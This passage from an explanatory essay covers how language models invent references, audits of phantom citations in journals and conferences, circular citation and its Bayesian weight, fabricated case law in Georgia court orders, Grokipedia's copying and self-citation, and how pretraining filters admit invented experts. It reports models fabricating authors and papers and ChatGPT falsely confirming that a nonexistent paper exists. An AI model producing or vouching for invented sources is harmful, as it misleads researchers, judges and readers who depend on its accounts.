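Only 14.9% of all answers were correct in every field the researchers checked. The author list was again the weak point, because models often got the first author right and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of these cases and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Checking only whether the paper exists would make the two models look about equally good.

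Newer models did better. The five that came out in 2026 invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references. Declining is the right response if the model can't identify a suitable paper, but we can't compare rates of invention without also looking at rates of refusal.

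The test was probably harder than an ordinary request, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was a phantom that had appeared in print, and there may be no real paper that supports the passage. Using printed phantoms also let the researchers check whether models repeat phantoms already in circulation. The models rarely did. The average similarity between the model's title and the printed phantom was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

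For now, most phantom references seem to be new inventions, but Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes a possible exception. A phantom reference to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d" appeared in the first version of a preprint and later in a NeurIPS 2025 paper by different authors. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it from the preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves.

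### Why the rates vary

Models invent fewer references on subjects that their training data covers well. The 13 models in *GhostCite* invented an average of 28.80% of their references for research on language processing and 80.19% for digital libraries, a much smaller field. DeepSeek's model invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in arXiv's miscellaneous category for computer science. Naser cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

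Models are more likely to invent references when they cite recent work, because fewer texts mention it and papers published after training ended are entirely missing from the model's weights. In *GhostCite*, 27.61% of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Users can unknowingly get more invented references by asking for recent work. All ten models that Naser tested invented more references when he asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work.

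The evidence on list length is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell when they asked for more. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, for example, got 55% of titles right in lists of five and 34% in lists of 15. *GhostCite* found no consistent effect between 10 and 30 references, perhaps because most of the decline happens before 10. Citation style made no measurable difference in Chen and colleagues' tests.

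Search should help more than any change of wording, because the model can copy a reference from a page in its prompt, but there is little direct evidence for this. *GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from switching search on, but it used the settings of a third-party service, which may not have activated the developers' own search tools. Topaz and colleagues did not test search. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that they tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent an entire paper and failed every time, though its references had extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. ChatGPT can search the web, which may partly explain the contrast with GPT-5's rate of 50.92% in *GhostCite*.

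### How many reach the published record

Authors can delete phantom references before they submit a paper, and reviewers and editors can catch others. Audits of published papers measure what remains. The broadest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (which covers social science, law and the humanities), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

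Their software first looked up each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers then removed websites and other non-academic sources, repaired titles that the software had misread, and tried Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but this had also happened before ChatGPT, mostly because of formatting faults and works missing from the databases. They therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. In simplified form:

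estimated share of hallucinated references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

This gives an estimate for a whole archive but can't identify individual hallucinated references. The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 it had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Almost two-thirds of the estimate for August comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a 10% sample of papers.

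Most of the affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. We would expect this if ordinary authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

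Part of the increase may still have other causes, such as paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts), though these can use language models too. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a separate audit in *The Lancet* found patterns typical of paper mills. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core co-authors and together contained 15 fabricated references.

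*GhostCite* examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight machine learning and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 assistants checked by hand over about a month. More than half were real. The assistants confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers examined. The share of papers affected rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

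GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations mentioned earlier by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. The citations appeared in 53 papers, or about 1% of those scanned (the company's website also gives the number as 51). Most of the 53 papers had one or two, and one had 13. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published the full text of each citation, so anyone can look them up. Ansari points out that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The reviewers missed a reference whose first author was listed as "Firstname Lastname".

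Reviewers rarely look for nonexistent references. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of all 94 respondents admitted to copying reference data into their own papers without checking it. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Some are presumably real works that the databases lack, so researchers had no reason to remove them. Corrections after publication are also rare. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

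Bienz and colleagues found 38 citations with wrong or untraceable titles in the 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing, and none in the 2021 proceedings. Somebody seems to have supplied a paper to match one of the untraceable titles. It turned up on ResearchGate as an unfinished text with empty figures, posted on the day that submissions to the conference closed. The uploader has since added 40 similar papers.

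### Why the audits disagree

Published rates of nonexistent references range from a few hundredths of a percent to about 5%, partly because some are measured per reference and others per paper. A paper often has 40 or more references, so a low rate per reference can produce a much higher rate per paper. *GhostCite* found 739 invalid citations, which are 0.03% of all the citations it checked but affect 1.07% of the papers.

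The definition of a bad reference matters at least as much. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two likely hallucinated references, while GPTZero found one or more in only about 1% of the papers it scanned from the same conference. *Phantom References* also counts references to real papers if the author list is substantially wrong, and models get author lists wrong more often than any other part of a reference. False alarms may also explain some of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tried the checking tool from *Phantom References* on a small test set, and it flagged 36 of 71 genuine references.

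Audits that match only titles have the opposite weakness, because they accept a real title with invented authors. A reference with invented details can even have a working identifier. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports one that gave the correct arXiv number of "Self-Refine", a well-known paper, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title.

Databases limit what an audit can find. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), an audit published in *The Lancet*, covered nearly as many papers as Zhao and colleagues did, but checked only references with a PubMed number. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers over a little more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit probably missed most phantom references, because they have no PubMed number of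 their own and it could catch them only if they carried another paper's number. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if genuine references have become harder to match since 2022, for example because authors cite more material that the databases lack.

Human error accounts for a large part of some counts of invalid citations. *GhostCite* describes a 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT's release, that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. The eight conferences in *GhostCite* published 14,607 papers in 2025, of which about 235 had an invalid citation. The average rate of the previous five years would have produced about 130, so the increase is roughly 105. Attributing all 235 to AI would more than double its apparent contribution.

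Audits can also count references as fabricated by mistake. İlter first reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. His software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them and fragments of tables looked like citations. When he used the papers' source files instead and checked doubtful cases by hand, he found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. None of them was among the 939 "phantoms" in his first report. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30.

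| Audit | Material | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
| Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*) | PubMed Central, 2025 | Untraceable titles with a PubMed number | 0.22% of papers |
| *GhostCite* | Eight conferences, 2025 | Untraceable or seriously wrong titles | 1.61% of papers |
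| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | Citations that its staff judged fabricated | About 1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Two or more untraceable works or wrong author lists | About 5% of papers |
| İlter | 50 survey papers, 2025–26 | Fabrications confirmed by hand | 0.14% of references |

The audits agree much better on the trend. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. The rise is better established than any single rate, because a flawed method can still detect an increase if it stays the same from year to year.

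### Whom phantom references credit

Some phantom references name authors who don't exist, but many credit real researchers with papers they never wrote. Zhao and colleagues studied this in arXiv papers by linking the names in unmatched references to the profiles of published authors. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to have a profile than names in real ones. Researchers who did have a profile had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field.

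The credit also went more often to people with male names, by 6.4 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 84% to 91%. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and guessing gender from names is unreliable. A preference for prominent authors is easier to explain, because their names appear in more reference lists, so a model is more likely to produce them when it fills in the author field. If most of the prominent authors in a field are men, the same process would also favour male names.

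Even a reference to a real paper can take credit from its authors and give it to other people. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example in which the title and conference are correct but every author is wrong, and the people named instead are all prominent in computing education.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at the genuine references in papers that contained hallucinated ones. These too favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with the reference lists of similar papers. The researchers suspect that language models recommended many of these genuine references. If so, models probably shift more credit through real references than through phantom ones, because there are far more real ones.

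## Circular citation and why copies are not independent evidence

People tend to trust a claim more when several sources make it, which is reasonable only if the sources learned it independently. In circular citation, the sources all took the claim from one origin, sometimes the same page that now cites them. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. For example, in 2001, forged documents appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger, and several agencies passed the story on. A US intelligence official later said that people had not recognised "the same bad information coming in different doors".

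On Wikipedia the loop usually begins when somebody adds a claim without a source. A journalist copies it into an article without mentioning Wikipedia. Later an editor notices that the claim needs a source and cites the journalist's article. In 2014, for example, an anonymous user wrote that the British comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned this, an editor cited an article that *The Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, had published after the Wikipedia edit. Gorman denied the story on his television show in 2016.

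Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, named this loop "citogenesis" in November 2011, as a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. Once the loop has closed, checking the footnote no longer helps, because the reader will find the claim in a real newspaper.

### What several sources are worth

Two sources are independent if, once we know whether a claim is true, learning that one of them made it does not change how likely the other is to make it. Two historians who worked in different archives are roughly independent. They will often agree, but only because both are responding to the same facts. A reporter who copies a Wikipedia article will agree with it whether or not it is correct.

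Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference. For independent sources,

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃,

where L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a source makes the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that it makes the claim if it is false. Suppose that a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each source would make the claim with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false, so L = 4. Three independent sources bring the odds to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

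Now suppose that two of the three copied the other one. A copier who prints whatever the original contains will repeat a false claim just as readily as a true one, so L = 1 for the copies. The odds are then 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, and a hundred more copies wouldn't change them. If the original source invented the claim without regard to the truth, its own L is also 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If a hoaxer deliberately chose a false claim, the report is evidence against it and the probability falls below 10%.

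Usually we don't know whether the sources copied each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they did. Then

P(three reports | true) = 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656
P(three reports | false) = 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104

The combined likelihood ratio is 6.3, which gives a probability of 41%. This is much closer to the figure for copies than to the figure for independent sources, because three independent sources would rarely all make the same false claim, while copying easily produces such agreement. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the probability from 88% to 69%.

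| What lies behind three matching reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 64 | 88% |
| Probably independent, 10% chance of copying | 19.9 | 69% |
| 50% chance of copying | 6.3 | 41% |
| One source and two copies | 4 | 31% |
| One invention and two copies | 1 | 10% |

The calculation describes how a careful reader should count sources. Pretraining does not discount copies, so they raise the probability a model assigns to a claim just as independent pages do.

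### Three loops and how people found them

The writer Alex Haley grew up hearing that his ancestor Kunta Kinte had been kidnapped into slavery near the Gambia River. He told the story to a group of Gambian experts, who looked for a griot, a traditional oral historian, to confirm it. They found Kebba Fofana, whose account was strikingly similar, and Haley based his novel *Roots* (1976) on the match. Newspapers began to question it in April 1977. Fofana turned out not to be a true griot, and his account retold the story Haley had brought to the Gambia, so his agreement with Haley added no evidence for it.

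In February 2012 a prankster edited Wikipedia's article on the toaster to credit the invention to Alan MacMasters, a friend of his. A year later he added a biography and doctored portrait of a fictitious Victorian scientist with that name. News outlets repeated the story, and Wikipedia editors then cited their articles as sources. For ten years, nobody who relied on the footnotes discovered the problem. In July 2022 a 15-year-old reader said on Reddit that the portrait looked wrong, which soon led to the hoax's exposure.

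In 2008 a student added to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark. On 21 June 2010 *The Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and *The Daily Telegraph* all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The shared date and detail of about ten animals in Cumbria suggest that all four worked from the same study or press release, so they should not be counted as four independent sources. The nickname also reached books from two university presses before an article in *The New Yorker* told its history in 2014. Its authority came from the newspapers and presses that printed it, since no expert, real or invented, was involved.

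Details like the ten animals are often the best evidence of copying. Accurate sources agree because the facts are the same, so their agreement on a true statement shows little about where they got it. A shared mistake, however, is hard to explain without a common origin. Algorithms that infer copying use the same idea.

### Whether a careful copier adds evidence

A newspaper's decision to repeat a claim can, in principle, add evidence, because editors don't print everything they read. Suppose an editor passes every true claim and rejects half of the false ones. Her decision to print then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2. One original source with L = 4 and one such editor bring the probability to 47%, and a second editor who checks in a different way brings it to 64%. It would take four such editors to match the evidence from two further independent sources.

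But the checks have to differ from each other. If both editors look the claim up on Wikipedia, the second check adds no evidence to the first, and if the claim came from Wikipedia, neither check adds any.

Copiers may also check much less than this. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian aarontay (2025), cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. If those who had read the paper caught every false claim and the rest caught none, copiers would pass on 80% of false claims. The likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and one such copy would raise the probability that the claim is true from 31% to 36%. The estimate is for academics, who have more reason to read their sources than a reporter on a deadline.

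### Phantom references that gather citations

This estimate seems to lead to an absurd result for one phantom reference that aarontay investigated. The reference credits two real education researchers with a paper they never wrote, and it has 43 citations in Google Scholar. If each citation multiplied the odds that the paper exists by 1.25, all 43 would multiply them by about 15,000, and we could be almost certain that the paper is real.

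Counting only the authors who cited a reference is a mistake. Suppose that 54 authors came across the reference. Eleven looked for the paper, couldn't find it and left the reference out, and the other 43 cited it. Google Scholar lists the 43 but has no record of the 11, although their failed searches are the only real evidence about whether the paper exists. A count of copies is therefore weak evidence, even if some copiers are careful, unless we also know how many people considered the claim and dropped it.

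Google Scholar makes such references look more official. To count citations, it extracts the reference list from each paper and tries to match every entry to a document in its index. When it cannot find a match, it may create a record for the missing work, labelled as a citation. The record has a title, authors and a citation count, but no abstract and usually no link to a text. This is useful for genuine books and reports, many of which are not online, but it also creates records for phantom references, which other services can then pass on. Some library systems, for example, generate a catalogue page for the missing work with a button to request a copy. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create records for unmatched references.

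Chatbots can contribute to circular citation. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it wrongly confirmed that the paper existed and pointed to a page on another journal's website that only cited it. A paid version sometimes found a social media post by the supposed authors that exposed the reference as fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. Searching the web therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from phantom references, since the pages it finds may repeat the error.

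It is doubtful that a language model started this loop. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the reference may have begun as a human mistake. But those papers come from very poor journals whose dates may be false, like those of the backdated records on Zenodo. Models also seem to learn few individual phantom references in pretraining, judging by Topaz and colleagues' test, and aarontay thinks such errors are too rare in the training data to have much influence. For now, phantom references more likely spread through authors who copy reference lists and chatbots that search the web.

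### Invented cases in court orders

Courts turn one side's claim into an official statement more directly than newspapers do. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, explains that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. The lawyer who wins a motion sends the judge a proposed order, and the judge signs it. If the draft cites an invented case, the lawyer's false citation becomes part of the court's order.

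This happened in a divorce case in Georgia. The husband had notified his wife by publishing a notice, and she later asked the court to reopen the case, saying he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025. Judge Watkins (2025) explains in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have prepared the order. The lawyer's reply to the appeal did not address the invented cases, and 11 of its 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant, including one supporting a request for legal fees. The Court of Appeals fined the lawyer the maximum of $2,500. It suspected that she had used AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

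The route is clearer in a murder case from the same state, because the prosecutor admitted it. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's May 2026 opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw), the prosecutor used AI software to write briefs against Payne's request for a new trial and then to draft the order denying it, and did not check the citations. The order, which the trial court issued in September 2025, contained at least nine citations to cases that either do not exist or do not support the point they are cited for.

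They came to light at the hearing of Payne's appeal in March 2026, when Chief Justice Nels Peterson listed the problems to the prosecutor, including three quotations that don't exist (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). She replied that she did not believe the citations had been in her draft, but the justices pointed out that the same cases were in her briefs. The court later suspended her from appearing before it for six months and sent the matter back for a new order, which neither side's lawyers may write. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a third Georgia order with a hallucinated error, also drafted by a lawyer for one side, which came before the Court of Appeals in June 2026.

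If a judge signs a draft without looking up the cases, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1, although readers of the order will assume that it is much higher. The citation would become circular if another lawyer or a chatbot then cited the order as authority for the invented case. The appeals in *Shahid* and *Payne* removed the orders' legal force first. Courts are better placed than newspapers and journals to catch invented sources, because there is usually an opponent with a strong reason to check. An order that nobody appeals doesn't get this second look.

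### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and other companies' chatbots now cite it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* describes a test in which *The Guardian* asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions and ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. ChatGPT cited it on obscure subjects, such as the ownership of Iranian foundations, but not on widely covered ones, such as the attack on the US Capitol. One answer repeated discredited claims about the historian Richard Evans.

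Journalists chose these questions, so nine citations in a dozen or so answers is not a typical rate. A March 2026 count by the marketing-data firm Ahrefs gives a better sense of scale. It found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems and about 25 million of Wikipedia, or about one Grokipedia citation for every 70 of Wikipedia (quoted in DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

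Grokipedia takes much of its text from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. They found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained passages identical to Wikipedia's, such as the entry on an Indian power station, which repeats the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Yet only 445 of Grokipedia's citations, about one in 100,000, led to Wikipedia or its sister sites. Triedman does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the same organisation as Wikipedia, but the researchers published their data, so others can repeat the comparison.

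A chatbot that cites Wikipedia and Grokipedia for the same statement may therefore have only one source. A careful reader could learn this from the notice at the foot of a Grokipedia page, but the model may never receive that notice.

Grokipedia also cites conversations with Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to chats that users had shared on X. In one of these chats, a user asked Grok for damaging information about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok's answer described its findings as partly "speculative", but a claim from it appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the chat cited as the source. The researchers call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". The same model, or a closely related one, produced both the claim and the evidence for it. Such citations were rare, at roughly one in 40,000, and copying from Wikipedia affects far more of the encyclopedia.

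Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most, against two for Wikipedia. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which classified the citations in matching articles, found that academic works make up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. The same was true of 88% of the pairs in a set of 200 articles on core topics from September 2026. The results are compatible, because a ranking of the most cited sites does not measure the academic share of all citations. Grokipedia also has about twice as many citations as Wikipedia but fewer per thousand words, because its articles are so long. Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one source from Wikipedia's blacklist in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's.

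The label "fact-checked by Grok", which appears on many Grokipedia articles, is weak evidence of a careful copier of the kind discussed above, because a model that checks its own article will probably miss many of the errors it made while writing. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalism professor Bill Adair (2026) found 32 errors in the labelled article about himself. Another article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002, and so described a nonexistent Pulitzer-winning journalist with 19 years in the minor leagues.

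### How well open correction works

Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article and see its full history, and this openness does remove most hoaxes. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied Wikipedia articles that editors had identified as hoaxes. They found that most were caught quickly and had little impact, while a small number survived for a long time and had many links from other websites. Famous cases such as MacMasters come from this second group, so they are poor evidence of how long a typical hoax lasts. The study also could not include undiscovered hoaxes.

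Other sources may copy a fabrication before editors remove it, even if they remove it quickly. In March 2009, just after the composer Maurice Jarre died, a student in Dublin added an invented quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia article. Editors deleted it because it had no source, but several newspapers had already copied it into their obituaries, where it stayed until the student wrote to them about a month later.

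Copies can also bring a deleted claim back. In 2007 somebody wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Editors removed the statement in 2010. It returned in 2015 with a source from 2011, when the word had already begun to appear in books. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the original edit, but by then enough people were using "fluffle" that it had arguably become a real word.

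Wikipedia's preference for published sources sometimes keeps an error in place. In 2009 a user gave 1991 as the release year of a well-known Casio watch, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told that the year was 1989, but the wrong date was hard to remove because the BBC is normally reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after a Las Vegas television station discussed the mistake in 2019, because they could then cite the station.

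Grokipedia offers much less opportunity for correction. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok approves or rejects them. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April 2026, although the system had earlier approved or carried out 76.5% of factual corrections. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Archived copies of about 480 pages also showed no change to the text. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September. If Wikipedia's editors corrected an error during those five months, any copy of that error in Grokipedia would have stayed online for chatbots to find.

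## How such text gets into training corpora

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, but pages that quote fabricated authorities can still enter pretraining corpora because the usual filters don't check whether the people quoted exist. The filters check whether a page is readable prose in the right language and whether it repeats another page.

Most developers keep their filters secret. The best-documented exception is FineWeb, a dataset of English web text from the AI company Hugging Face. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains each step and the reason for it, so we can trace an article through the process.

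Suppose a content farm publishes 800 words on compost tea, a liquid fertiliser. In it, Dr Elena Vasquez, an expert Claude used to invent often, says that compost tea doubles the number of fungi in garden soil within a month. The article and its claim are made up for illustration.

### From the crawl to the rules

FineWeb is built from Common Crawl, a free web archive. A nonprofit adds a new snapshot of the web to it about once a month. Its crawler collects pages that anyone can open, and misses those behind logins or on sites that block crawlers. A content farm depends on visitors from search engines and has little reason to block crawlers, so the article is probably in the archive. Newspapers with paywalls are more likely to be missing.

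A program called trafilatura then extracts the main text and drops menus, headers and footers. It doesn't check whether the article is accurate, and it can remove evidence that the expert is invented. Dr Vasquez's synthetic portrait is lost, and so might be a notice at the foot of the page saying that the site's experts are composite characters.

Next, a blocklist removes adult sites, and a language classifier keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. Other rules remove pages that don't look like prose, such as those that are very short, repeat themselves or contain few common English words. Penedo and colleagues also tested over 50 statistics as possible filters and kept three. These remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. An article that a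 language model wrote in full sentences and paragraphs passes these filters easily. Another rule removes pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin of unfinished websites. It may catch some of the invented customers in web-design templates if the site's owner left the dummy Latin in too.

The researchers chose these filters by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing their scores on eight standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Removing text with invented experts would hardly change such scores, so this method gives developers no reason to look for it.

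Real sites with invented authors pass rules of this kind. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) searched for websites that consist mostly of machine-written text, considering only pages that passed the quality rules of Dolma, another open training dataset. They found 18 sites with a shared advertising account and over 290,000 posts in total, each site crediting all its articles to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. At least 15 pages from each site had passed the rules, but the study does not show that any of the posts is in a training corpus.

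### What a quality classifier rewards

Many developers then score each page with a small model called a quality classifier and keep only the highest-scoring pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Models trained on the selection did better on tests of knowledge, and their score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, rose from 33% to 37%.

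The developers of DCLM, another open dataset, trained their classifier on examples instead of ratings. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) explains that they labelled ordinary web text as low quality and text from two sources as high quality: ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The classifier estimates how likely a page is to belong with the high-quality text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages in the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, are the top 10% by this score.

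Neither classifier measures truth. Truth was also not among the criteria that *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports giving to human annotators, who were to mark a text as high quality if it was grammatical, well written, coherent and useful. *DataMan* (2025) describes a model that does rate accuracy, as one of 14 criteria. However, its prompt contains only the text, so the model might mark down a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but it cannot look up Dr Vasquez.

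Some developers also give their classifiers machine-written text as examples of quality. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists "high-quality synthetic data" among the good examples for one of its classifiers, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists textbook-style content from language models. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of quality. A clear, explanatory article with a named expert would then score well, and its references, real or not, would make it look more like the quality examples. This is an inference from the training examples, and testing it would require scoring otherwise identical articles with and without an invented expert.

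The classifier is still the step most likely to remove the compost article, because it removes about nine-tenths of all pages. FineWeb-Edu also favours subjects such as education and history over business, entertainment, travel and property, which would exclude many of the invented experts in newspapers. But the classifier is just as likely to remove a genuine article on the same subject and in the same style. These classifiers don't use a page's source or date, so they have no obvious way to reduce the share of invented experts among the pages that remain.

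### Why copies and paraphrases survive

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise it. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that compares short numerical fingerprints instead of whole pages. Their software splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words. Let s be the number of sequences that two pages share, divided by the number that occur in either page. The software treats the pages as duplicates with probability

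P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

because it computes 14 groups of eight fingerprints for each page, and a match on all eight in any group is enough. P is 77% for s = 0.75, but only 5% for s = 0.5 and less than 0.1% for s = 0.3.

If another site copies the compost article word for word, the software will therefore almost certainly detect the copy and keep only one version, but it will miss a paraphrase. "Compost tea doubles the number of fungi in garden soil, says Dr Elena Vasquez" makes nearly the same claim as "According to Dr Elena Vasquez, compost tea can double the fungi in garden soil", but the two sentences share no five-word sequence. A language model can write fifty such versions of an article within minutes, and each would count as a separate document.

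*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports only 1,729 near-duplicates among 159.6 million machine-written documents and cites this as evidence that the documents are diverse. However, the comparison used sequences of 60 units instead of five, and two texts could make all the same points without sharing a 60-unit sequence.

Even exact copies can survive, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each snapshot. They first tried removing them across all 96 snapshots, but this discarded up to 90% of the pages in the oldest snapshots and hardly improved the models trained on the result. In a 2013 snapshot, the pages they had kept were worse than those they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. If the compost article stays online unchanged for two years, FineWeb can include it many times.

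*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer open pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents and kept the most recent version from each group of duplicates. Its developers cite earlier research in which pages with more duplicates tended to be of higher quality, and they designed the process so that they could later repeat the best pages. The number of copies may be a useful signal of quality on average, but a developer who relied on it would also favour a press release that fifty newspapers had printed, even if the expert it quotes does not exist.

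In the last step, developers mix the web pages with selected sources. OLMo 2's mix adds academic papers, mathematics, code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. These sources can also contain fabricated authorities, such as citations of nonexistent works in arXiv papers and undiscovered hoaxes on Wikipedia. Some developers also combine web datasets filtered by different classifiers, so an article that one classifier rejects can still get in through another. *SmolLM2* (2025), for example, reports that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well, because FineWeb-Edu helped more with educational tests and DCLM with common sense.

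### How much of the web machines write

Older web pages also contain invented experts, but language models have made them much easier to produce. The machine-written share of the web therefore gives some idea of how much suspect material reaches the filters. The main estimates of that share from 2025 and 2026 differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

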